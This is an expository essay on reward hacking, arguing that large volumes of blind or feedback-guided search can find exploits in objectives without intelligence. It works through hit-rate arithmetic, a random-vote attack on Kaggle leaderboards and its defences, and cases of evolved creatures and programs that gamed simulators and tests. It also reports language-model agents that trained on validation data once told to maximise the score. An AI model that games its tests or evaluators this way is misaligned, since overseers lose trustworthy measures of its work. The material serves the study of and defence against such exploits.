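# Search Volume as a Substitute for Intelligence in Finding Exploits of an Objective

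## What search volume is and how it trades against skill

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, happens when an optimiser scores well on a measure of a task but fails at the task itself. The optimiser may be a person, an evolutionary program, a neural network in training or a script that submits random guesses. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind that drew on about 60 collected cases, gives the example of a student who gets the right answers by copying a classmate's homework but learns nothing.

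An optimiser can find such loopholes without ingenuity by trying an enormous number of things. Weak optimisers may therefore be less safe than they seem from Krakovna and colleagues' warning that a very good algorithm might find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. How far this kind of search gets depends on the probability that an attempt finds a loophole and the resources each attempt takes, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

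### A quiz with unlimited retakes

Suppose the homework is an online quiz with ten questions and four options for each. Students may resubmit as often as they like, and only full marks count as a pass. The teacher's *true objective* is for students to learn the material, but the teacher measures a *proxy objective*, the quiz score. The grading software is the *evaluator*, each submission is one *evaluation*, and the number of submissions a student makes (or the hours they take) is the *search budget*. Full marks from guesswork would be an *exploit*, a solution that scores well on the proxy objective but fails the true one.

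The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which reward hacking is only optimisation that raises the proxy and makes the true objective worse. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, also counts cases where the true objective does not change. In one of Wahi's examples, from a production system, a small change to a prompt raised the share of explanations that passed an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve. The wider definition also fits the quiz better, since guessing doesn't reduce what the student knows.

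Almost every proxy has exploits. A score equal to the true objective plus a constant is an exception because, as Wahi points out, it ranks everything correctly, so nobody can game it. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the case when it concludes from a theorem by Skalse and colleagues that every non-trivial proxy has exploits. Few real scores match the true objective that closely, so the practical question is how hard an exploit is to find, which depends heavily on what the optimiser knows.

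A student who fills in the quiz at random and learns only whether each attempt passed or failed is doing *blind search*. There are 4^10 (about 1.05 million) ways to fill it in, so each submission has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of passing.

If the site shows the total score, the student can change one answer at a time and keep whatever raises it. This takes at most 31 submissions, and the student doesn't need to know why any answer is right. This is *feedback-guided search*. Evolution works the same way, by repeatedly keeping what did well and varying it.

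Gradient-based learning, the method used to train modern neural networks, gets more information from each evaluation. It uses calculus to work out, for every adjustable number in the network at once, whether a small increase or decrease would raise the score. A rough equivalent in the quiz would be a site that marks each question separately. The student could then correct all ten answers in parallel and would need at most four submissions.

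Lastly, the student might reason about the evaluator: open the page's source code, find the answer key sitting there, and submit once.

The same exploit has taken a million submissions in one case, and 31, four and one in others. But a million submissions is not many for a computer. A script that submits ten random answer sheets a second would need about 29 hours on average, and its author wouldn't need to know anything about the subject or the website's code.

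Language models are hard to place in this ranking. In *best-of-n sampling*, a program draws n answers from a model and keeps the one that the evaluator scores highest. The model's training shapes the candidates, but choosing among them requires no understanding. Wahi states that an optimiser need not understand the evaluator's defect, and that whether best-of-n finds a rare exploit depends on how likely the model is to produce it and on the number of draws.

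### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Call the probability that one try finds an exploit the *hit rate*, p. One try misses with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, n of them all miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With a hit rate of one in a thousand, 100 tries give a 9.5% chance of at least one hit, 1,000 tries give 63% and 3,000 give 95%. The chance cannot exceed the number of tries times the hit rate, a bound that *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) derives from Bernoulli's inequality. Someone defending the evaluator can use this bound to estimate the most that search volume could achieve. For example, a million tries have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding an exploit with a hit rate of one in a billion.

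The search always makes one try. With probability 1 − p, that try misses and the search starts over. The expected number of tries, E, is therefore E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. If each try uses c units of a resource such as compute, a hit takes c/p units on average.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025) use this same ratio in *Cost-of-Pass* to price correct answers from language models, and note that it becomes infinite when the hit rate is zero. Even a very low hit rate may not be exactly zero. Wahi observes that, under ordinary settings, a language model gives some positive probability to every finite sequence of text it could output, although that probability can be so small that no practical budget would be enough to find the sequence.

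The formula assumes that tries are independent and share a single hit rate. Submitting the same candidate a thousand times counts as one try. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated attempts by small language models on 128 mathematics problems, and repeated attempts to get leading models to comply with 159 harmful requests. The formula held for each problem or request, but the average success rate across them rose much more slowly, because a few had tiny hit rates and needed very many attempts.

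In a toy case where hit rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of targets not yet hit after n tries is 1/(n + 1). Nine tries leave 10% of them, 99 leave 1%, and 999 leave 0.1%, so each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many tries. For a single target, cutting the chance of failure from 10% to 1% takes only twice as many. Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that if the density of hit rates near zero behaves like p^(b−1), the share not yet hit shrinks like n^(−b). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law and relates it to cost.

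High search volume is a good way to find one exploit, because success depends mostly on the easiest one to find. It is a poor way to find all of them, so a designer who relies on random testing to patch every hole is likely to miss some.

### When a cleverer optimiser pays for itself

Take a simple optimiser with cost c₁ per try and hit rate p₁, and a cleverer one with c₂ and p₂. The cleverer one finds an exploit more cheaply when c₂/p₂ is less than c₁/p₁. Rearranged:

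p₂/p₁ > c₂/c₁.

The cleverer optimiser is worth using only if it raises the hit rate by a larger factor than it raises the resources needed per try.

Suppose a script produces candidates for a tenth of a cent each and finds an exploit once in 100,000 tries. Its expected cost per exploit is $100. A language model that reads the evaluator's code costs 50 cents per try, 500 times as much, so it has to succeed more often than once in 200 tries to cost less per exploit. If it succeeds once in 50 tries, an exploit costs $25. If it succeeds once in 1,000, still a hundred times the script's rate, an exploit costs $500 and the script is the better buy.

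These figures assume that scoring a candidate is free. Often it isn't, because an evaluation might take an hour in a simulator or a run on a physical robot. Adding a dollar per evaluation to both optimisers' costs would greatly change how they compare.

| Expected cost of one exploit | Script, 1 hit in 100,000 | Model, 1 hit in 1,000 | Model, 1 hit in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free evaluations | $100 | $500 | $25 |
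| Evaluations at $1 each | $100,100 | $1,500 | $75 |

Each optimiser has the same skill in both rows. When checking a candidate takes far more resources than thinking of it, nearly any gain in hit rate is worth the extra thinking. Volume can make up for lower skill only when each evaluation takes few resources. A hard cap on evaluations favours skill even more strongly. If the site locks the account after five submissions, the script has a 0.005% chance of success, while the model that hits once in 50 tries still has almost a 10% chance.

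Erol and colleagues measured a similar trade-off, for correct answers rather than exploits, using models from 2024 and early 2025. On two-digit addition, a correct answer cost about $0.00005 with the small Llama-3.1-8B and about $0.019, nearly 400 times as much, with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for school students, o1 was cheaper, at $2.85 per correct answer compared with $15.33 for the small model. The method uses the price of a human expert wherever the expert is cheaper than the model, so the small model's contest figure is, if anything, too low. Both models nearly always succeed on easy tasks, so the one with the lower price per try is cheaper overall. On hard tasks, the small model succeeds so much less often that its lower price per try doesn't make up the difference.

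The ratio also determines where to look next. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, an operations research paper, considers an object hidden in one of several boxes, each with its own probability of holding the object and its own cost of searching. When the reward is the same for every box, the best strategy either searches the box with the highest chance of success per unit of cost or gives up. Skill helps a searcher estimate the probabilities, and a searcher who has no idea which boxes are likely has to treat them all as equally likely.

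### How partial feedback changes the odds

So far the hit rate has been fixed, but feedback can raise it by many orders of magnitude. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) considers a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar working blindly would try half of the 100^10 combinations on average, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can work on one dial at a time and needs to try only about 500 settings on average.

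Suppose an exploit needs four steps, and a random try gets each step right with probability one in a thousand. If the score rises only after all four are right, a blind search needs about a trillion tries on average. If the score rises after each correct step and the search keeps the steps it has found, each step takes 1,000 tries on average and the whole exploit about 4,000. At a thousand tries a second, the first search takes about 32 years and the second about four seconds. Even a single intermediate rise in the score, after the second step, reduces the trillion tries to about two million, which take a little over half an hour.

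This assumes that the steps come one at a time and that each shows up in the score. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested how much such intermediate rewards matter when the steps are less orderly. Populations of small self-copying computer programs mutated and competed for processing time. The hardest function rewarded, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and marks the positions where they agree. When simpler logic functions also earned processing time, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When only EQU earned it, none of 50 did, even though those populations tested more variants on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million).

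The experimenters wanted EQU to evolve, so this was not an exploit, but mutation and selection work the same way whether or not a function is wanted. Lenski and colleagues also withdrew the reward for one or two of the simpler functions at a time, in 36 combinations. EQU still appeared in 124 of 360 populations, so no particular simpler function was essential. In three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU with every reward in place, it depended on a mutation that had been harmful when it arose one step earlier, so a search that discarded every harmful mutation would have missed those routes.

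Designers give partial credit to make a task easier to learn, but this can unintentionally reward the steps of an exploit. Krakovna and colleagues describe a boat-racing game, Coast Runners, in which the designers gave points for hitting green blocks along the course. The best policy under that score was to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly, without finishing the race.

Simon named previous experience as a second source of selectivity, besides feedback. A searcher who has solved a similar problem tries the old solution first. Training gives a language model a large amount of something like this experience, which raises its hit rate even before the first evaluation.

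### Counting selection in bits

Hit rates in these problems range from one in fifty to less than one in a trillion, so a logarithmic scale is useful. The blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposed scoring an outcome by finding the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, then taking the base-two logarithm of one over that share. An outcome in the best millionth scores about 20 bits.

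The best of n random tries typically lands somewhere around the top 1/n of outcomes, so n tries of blind search give about log₂ n bits of selection. A thousand tries give about 10 bits, a million 20 and a trillion 40, with each additional bit requiring twice as many tries. Simon noted the same relation in a footnote, crediting H. Jacobson, that the expected time to reach a state grows exponentially with the information in it. For best-of-n sampling, Wahi cites an exact upper bound from Beirami and colleagues. The selected answers can differ from the model's ordinary ones by at most log n − (n − 1)/n, measured in natural-log units of KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). For n = 1,000, the bound is about 8.5 bits.

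The four-step exploit takes 40 bits to find. Four thousand blind tries provide only 12, but with a signal after each step, the same number of tries provides 10 bits for each of the four steps. Skill can also be measured in bits. A model that costs 500 times as much per try as a script must add about 9 bits of knowledge to each try to break even.

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post objected that his measure doesn't account for the number of trials. A lucky script and an expert who reach the same outcome get the same score, even if the script took a million tries and the expert took one. In a later discussion, *how to measure optimisation power*, a defender replied that the measure already accounts for resource use implicitly, since a system that spends all its time on calculation and achieves nothing scores zero. That works for comparing systems on a fixed budget, but not when the budgets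 differ by a factor of a million, which is the case of interest here.

Yudkowsky distinguished power from intelligence. The post ends by defining intelligence as *efficient* optimisation across many domains, and Yudkowsky later suggested dividing the bits of optimisation by the resources used. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes an older definition by the AI researchers Lenat and Feigenbaum, who described intelligence as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what looks like an immense search space. By either definition, a blind search that finds an exploit after a trillion tries is powerful but unintelligent. Its lack of intelligence may not matter to the designer whose evaluator it has beaten.

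The remaining question, an empirical one, is whether blind or feedback-guided search could have found a given exploit in a practical number of tries, or whether finding it took an optimiser that understood the task. There are records of how many tries exploits took on leaderboards, in physics simulators, in fuzzing (running a program on many random inputs) and against reward models that score thousands of sampled answers.

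## Random guesses that climbed a machine-learning leaderboard

In a machine-learning competition, the organiser publishes one set of examples with the right answers (labels) and another without them, and participants predict the missing labels. On Kaggle, the most widely used competition platform, a submission is just a list of labels. The server compares it with the hidden answers and posts the score on a public leaderboard. Participants can then revise and resubmit. The score is a proxy for how well a participant's model would predict new cases.

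Kaggle randomly splits the hidden labels into two parts. The public part produces the live scores, and the private part decides the final ranking after the competition closes. Participants submit predictions for both without knowing which labels are public. If someone's public score is much better than their private one, they have probably exploited the public labels.

### Majority votes among random lists

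Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a way to climb the public leaderboard without looking at the data. Suppose every label is 0 or 1 and the score is accuracy, the share of labels predicted correctly. The attacker does the following:

1. Generate k lists of labels by flipping a fair coin for every label.
2. Submit each list and note its score.
3. Throw away the lists that scored below one half.
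4. For each label, take the majority vote of the remaining lists, and submit the result.

A random list of guesses for n public labels gets n/2 right on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2. Its accuracy therefore averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is 0.79 percentage points for n = 4,000.

About half the lists score above one half by luck. A normally distributed quantity lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations from its mean, so the kept lists beat one half by an average of

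ε = √(2/π) × 1/(2√n) = 1/√(2πn).

For n = 4,000 this is 0.63 points. Every public label counts equally towards the score, so a kept list is right on each one with probability 50.63%.

The vote then amplifies the edge. About m = k/2 lists remain. On any one label, the number of correct votes averages m/2 + mε, with a standard deviation of √m/2. The correct answer is therefore ahead of a tie by an average of

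mε ÷ (√m/2) = 2ε√m = √(k/(πn))

standard deviations. The chance that the majority is right is Φ(√(k/(πn))), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For small z, Φ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/√(2π), so

measured accuracy ≈ 1/2 + 0.23 √(k/n).

With 4,000 public labels and 400 random lists, the correct answer leads by 0.18 standard deviations on each label, so the measured accuracy is about 57%.

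True accuracy doesn't improve, because the attacker chose the lists by their public scores, which contain no information about the private labels. On those labels, each vote is still a fair coin flip, and so is the majority vote.

Blum and Hardt prove that, in general, the final list's accuracy exceeds one half by at least a constant times √(k/n) with probability two-thirds. The attack only needs reported scores that are accurate to within 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points here. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which is precise enough for the attack on any test set of up to ten billion labels.

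The best of 400 random lists would score only about 52.3%. An accuracy of 57.1% is nine standard deviations above chance, so submitting random lists and keeping the best would take around 10^19 submissions to reach it. The vote needs 401 because it uses one bit of feedback from every submission (whether it scored above or below one half), while best-of-400 uses only the winner. The attacker has to understand how averages behave but doesn't need to know what the labels describe.

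Changing one label at a time, as in the quiz with a visible total, works less well than the vote when only a few submissions are allowed. Suppose the full list has 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 are public. Then 400 single changes would test about 133 public labels and correct about 67 of them, raising the score by 1.7 points. With about 12,000 submissions, this method would find every public label, while the vote would get only about 84% of them right. But a single label changes the score by just 0.025 points, so modest rounding would hide the change.

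Blum and Hardt simulated their attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of them public, and averaged the results of five repetitions. Under Kaggle's scoring, the public score quickly became less accurate as the number of submissions grew, while the final list of guesses scored close to chance on the other 8,000 labels. They ran the attack with scores rounded to five decimal places and with scores rounded to the nearest 0.0158 (1/√4,000).

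### Defences that reveal less

Kaggle protects the public leaderboard mainly by limiting how often participants can submit. The limit has a modest effect because score inflation grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so cutting submissions a hundredfold reduces inflation only tenfold. The private labels protect the final ranking but not the live one.

Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so the attacker learns nothing from most random lists. Even with no margin, only six or seven of 400 random lists would set a new record, which leaves the attacker very few lists to combine by vote.

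The Ladder's error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for any strategy. The proof works because few histories are possible. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a participant can improve by the margin only a limited number of times, and a short list of when those improvements came and the scores reported captures everything the participant has learned. For a fixed error, the number of submissions the Ladder can handle therefore grows exponentially with n, while under ordinary scoring it grows only in proportion to n.

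Blum and Hardt cite results showing that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² submissions if each may depend on earlier answers. The Ladder avoids this limit because it only has to keep track of the best submission, which is easier than scoring all of them accurately.

Withholding scores could also hide real progress. To test this, Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle photo-quality competition through a version of the leaderboard that sets its own margin, roughly one standard error of the difference between two submissions. In the top ten, two entries swapped places on the private leaderboard and three changed order on the public one, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

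The guarantee weakens if one person opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a defence for analysts who check findings from their own training data against a hidden "holdout" set. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares the results on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that the finding held up. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout result with added noise and deducts one from a budget, and it stops answering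 when the budget runs out.

Thresholdout can answer a number of queries exponential in n, the size of the holdout set, as long as fewer than roughly n² of them overfit the training data. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) gives the simpler rule that the permitted number of uses grows roughly as the square of the holdout's size. These are growth rates, and the constants matter a great deal in practice. Dwork and colleagues ran their own experiment with less noise and a lower threshold than their proof requires.

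In that experiment, an analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst selected 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. The classifier scored 63% on an ordinary holdout, though no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Thresholdout's estimate stayed accurate to within its tolerance of about four points. The analyst was following a common procedure and did not intend to cheat.

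### How much real leaderboards have overfitted

Scores in actual competitions are inflated much less than the attack makes possible. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores across 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. It found little sign of overfitting to the public labels. Even among the top submissions, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

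One of the competitions they list, Dogs vs. Cats, received 1,225 submissions scored on 3,750 public labels. By the formula above, that many random lists could have produced a measured accuracy 13 points above chance. The competitions with large gaps usually had either very small test sets or test sets that the organisers had not split at random into public and private parts. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) concludes that participants can easily overfit the public leaderboard, but it illustrates this with the competitions that had the largest average gaps, so it doesn't contradict the finding about typical competitions.

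Long-lived research benchmarks have also remained reliable for ranking models. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) summarises studies that built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but the models kept their order. The main cause of the drop seems to have been that the new images differed from the old ones.

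Fregonara and colleagues also directly tested the effect of choosing a model by its test score, which textbooks warn against. They trained 36,000 models with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate, and compared picking the best of 30 on the test set with picking it on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set inflated scores, but in 20 of the 24 combinations of model type and benchmark in their main comparison, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, the two methods gave the same test score in 48% of runs, almost always because they had picked the same model. Model rankings barely changed between the two methods.

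Thirty candidates is a small search, but raising the number to 100 for one network made little difference. A much larger search would take a lot of GPU time. The 36,000 models took about 8,000 hours, or 13 minutes each, whereas a computer can generate a random list of labels in a fraction of a second.

Trained models are also poorly suited to this kind of search because they resemble one another. Fregonara and colleagues cite evidence that models developed on the same benchmark often make very similar predictions, so a thousand submissions may amount to far fewer independent tries. Random lists don't have this similarity. Blum and Hardt suggest another reason, which is that researchers who pay attention only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect running the Ladder on themselves.

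A high number of submissions is therefore weak evidence of overfitting. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition on visual reasoning puzzles, had acknowledged about 10,000 scores against the same 100 private tasks. They considered the risk of overfitting non-trivial. The random vote would fail there because each answer is a whole grid of colours, so nearly all random grids would score zero and there would be nothing to select. The risk comes from developers who use the scores to adjust systems that already solve some of the puzzles.

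Language-model benchmarks are more vulnerable to the voting attack when they publish a separate score for each task. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, adapted the attack to four such benchmarks. Each submission was a random "router" that sent each question to one of two existing language models, and the final router followed the majority vote of the routers the attacker kept. In one condition, the attacker saw only new records in the overall score. In the other, the attacker saw a router's score on each task unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. They counted a "false winner" when the final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

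| Benchmark | Random submissions | False winners, overall records only | False winners, task-by-task scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 61.2% | 100% |

In 250 trials per benchmark, no final router ranked first on the held-out questions. Requiring each improvement to exceed half a percentage point, as the Ladder would, reduced false winners on HELM Capabilities to 8.4% when the attacker saw only overall records, but only to 66.8% when the attacker saw task-by-task scores. A submission can set a record on any of the many tasks, so reporting only improvements still reveals a lot.

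The attack took little compute because Allouah and Duchi could score every router from archived answers. Scoring 32,768 submissions would take far more compute on a live benchmark that had to run a language model on every question. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development runs into the problem.

AI agents that do machine-learning research could make many more submissions than human teams. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks, with up to several hundred rounds of feedback from a validation set. Scores on the validation set and on held-out data stayed close throughout. When the agents learned only whether each model beat the previous best, a one-bit version of the Ladder, they did as well or slightly better on the held-out data, so the exact scores had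 evidently helped them little.

Bertran and colleagues then gave the agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. For several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels, to make memorising more rewarding. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was now more than 10% better than the held-out score. The agents had often trained their models on the validation examples, which takes no search once the answers are available.

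## Evolved creatures and programs that exploited simulators

A physics simulator computes each score through thousands of small calculations, whereas a leaderboard compares a submission with stored answers. An error in any of the simulator's calculations can raise a score. Researchers who evolve virtual creatures and computer programs have run into such errors for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of their stories, many of which had circulated only by word of mouth.

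### The evolutionary loop

An evolutionary algorithm is a feedback-guided search that works on a whole population of candidates at once. Sims (1994), in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, shows a well-known example, in which creatures built from rigid blocks evolved to swim, walk, jump or follow a light. Each run went roughly like this:

1. Create about 300 creatures with random genes, which are coded instructions for growing a body and a simple nervous system.
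2. Put each creature in a simulated world for about ten seconds and score it, for example by how fast it swims. This score is the creature's *fitness*.
3. Keep the best fifth and delete the rest.
4. Refill the population with offspring of the survivors, giving the best scorers the most offspring. About 40% of offspring copy one parent and the others combine two, with random mutations.
5. Go back to step 2.

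The search receives one number per creature and uses it only to decide which genes to copy. It has no representation of what swimming is or how the simulator works.

The loop can still get much further than blind search with the same number of tries. Keeping the best fifth amounts to about 2.3 bits of selection per generation. If each generation built perfectly on the last, 100 generations would add up to about 230 bits, compared with about 15 from 30,000 blind tries. The true figure for the loop is lower because harmful mutations undo some of the gains.

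### Energy from faulty physics

Sims scored swimmers by their speed. The first version of the simulator used Euler's method, which moves every body part forward in short time steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. This works well for slow movements but badly for fast ones. Lehman and colleagues report that some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. The resulting errors accumulated as free energy, which pushed the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds.

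A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring shows why twitching faster pays. A real spring would conserve the weight's energy, but Euler's method multiplies it at every step by

1 + (2πfh)²,

where f is the number of bounces per second and h is the length of a step in seconds. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 4% more energy every second. At ten bounces a second, its energy grows about 51-fold every second.

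The gain rises smoothly with speed, so a search that keeps the fastest swimmers can reach the exploit through many small improvements. Someone who knew the formula could have predicted the exploit without running a simulation. Sims's published simulator used a more accurate method that adjusts the time step based on an estimate of its error.

The jumpers exploited a different flaw. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw it into the air. Evolution probably couldn't reach this exploit gradually, since the corners either triggered the error or didn't. Mutation had to produce the right contact by luck before selection could spread and refine it. Sims patched this bug too.

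In the walking experiments, the creatures exploited the scoring rather than a flaw in the physics. Sims rewarded average speed along the ground, and the creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Some added a somersault to travel further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature collapse before the test began, with friction and muscles switched off, until its centre of mass stopped sinking. Falling over worked again when Sims later had creatures compete for control of a cube. Some grew very tall and toppled onto it before their opponents reached it, so Sims made taller creatures start further back.

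In *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (2008), Krčah evolved bodies and controllers with a more elaborate algorithm, which starts from minimal structures and protects new designs from immediate competition with established ones. According to Lehman and colleagues, Krčah also tried to evolve jumping, and at first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few produced towers that scored well by standing still.

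Krčah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some creatures now appeared to jump nearly ten times as high. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Sims had measured the height of the creature's lowest part at each moment, which would have blocked this exploit because the head is lowest once the creature is upside down.

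Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved soft robots from cells of several materials and rewarded them for moving far from where they started. To save computing time, the simulator used shorter time steps only for robots with more cells, which were assumed to be less stable. According to Lehman and colleagues, robots evolved with only a few cells, which made the time steps so long that their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator corrected this with a strong upward push, and repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

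Here a robot's genes indirectly controlled one of the evaluator's settings. The team raised the minimum robot size, increased damping when robots touched the ground, and changed how the simulator calculated its time step.

### Programs that beat their tests

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to write control software for the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good program stops the aircraft quickly without putting too much strain on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

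Feldt expected this to take many generations, but Lehman and colleagues report that nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The programs were braking so hard that the calculated force exceeded the largest number the simulator could store and rolled over to zero, like an odometer that has run out of digits. The simulator therefore recorded no strain and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have been disastrous.

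Feldt (1998), in *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions*, reports breeding 435 versions of a brake controller to study whether different versions fail in the same situations. Lehman and colleagues write that the overflow episode led Feldt to propose using evolution to find software bugs.

GenProg, a program that repairs other programs, starts with buggy code and evolves changes to it. Its fitness score is the number of tests that the changed code passes. Lehman and colleagues describe three exploits:

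- Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave GenProg a faulty sorting program and tested whether its output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, and an empty list has nothing out of order.
- Another test compared a program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and the test gave full marks whenever the files were missing.
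- A third experiment limited how much processor time a program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used none.

The deleted files are an extreme case of tries that are not independent. After a single hit, the hit rate was 100% for every program the test scored, so all programs scored the same and the search had nothing to select on. In each of these projects, the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour.

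### How many tries the exploits took

Sims's runs usually lasted 50 to 100 generations. Each generation after the first had 240 new creatures, so a run took about 12,000 to 24,000 evaluations, or up to 30,000 if the program also retested the survivors. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on a 32-processor Connection Machine CM-5 supercomputer. That is 11 to 14 seconds of processor time per creature, which is consistent with Sims's remark that most of the ten-second tests ran at close to real time. The simulations took up most of the computing time, so Sims stopped tests early when a creature wasn't moving or was clearly doing worse than earlier survivors.

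The soft robots probably needed a search of similar size, since a later experiment with the same simulator and score used 30 robots for 300 generations, or at most 9,000 evaluations per run. Lehman and colleagues give no population sizes for Krčah, Feldt or GenProg. If Feldt and the GenProg researchers used a few hundred candidates per generation, as Sims did, "almost immediately" and "several generations" would mean between a few hundred and a few thousand evaluations.

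These are small budgets. The quiz script from earlier would get through 30,000 tries in 50 minutes.

An exploit that turns up this early probably has a high hit rate. Suppose it was among Feldt's first 1,000 candidates. If the hit rate had been below one in 20,000, the chance of that would have been at most 5%. Blind search would then have worked nearly as well, since selection had barely begun. The flaw itself also suggests a high hit rate, because very large braking forces in general could cause the overflow, not just one exact setting. Feldt also saw several near-perfect programs, which is hard to explain by one lucky mutation.

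How a search encodes its candidates also affects how often it finds exploits. In 1997, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output units grew exponentially, so it could easily choose very distant squares. It won many games by playing such a move at the start. Its opponents tried to expand their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed. A search over networks that could only choose squares near the existing pieces would never have found this exploit, however long it ran.

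Sometimes an exploit is also much simpler than the intended solution. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune tried to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could score perfectly by doing the opposite of what it had just done. Randomising the order removed the exploit. An evolutionary search is likely to find a simple exploit like this first because far fewer parts have to be right.

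The same applies to solutions that are not exploits. Watson and Ficici evolved small wheeled robots to drive towards a light and expected them to steer smoothly. Many spun their way there instead. The researchers found that a very large share of the possible genes produced spinning, while smooth steering needed a delicate balance that only a tiny share produced.

Partial credit, which caused the endless circling in Coast Runners, can also lead evolution to an exploit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to Lehman and colleagues' collection, describes an experiment in which Bird and Layzell evolved a physical circuit that was supposed to produce a steady 25 kHz signal. They had removed the capacitors that normally set the timing in such a circuit. To give the search somewhere to start, they also rewarded any measurable output, even noise. The search produced a radio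 receiver that used tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified signals from nearby computers. These signals were stable enough during the two-millisecond test to earn a nearly perfect score. An amplifier earned points even before it picked up a useful signal, so the search could build the exploit in stages.

### Fixing one flaw after another

Most of the repairs were simple once someone had seen the exploit, but one was often not enough. William Punch worked with physicists to evolve low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scored by a well-tested model of the forces between them. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the next results violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

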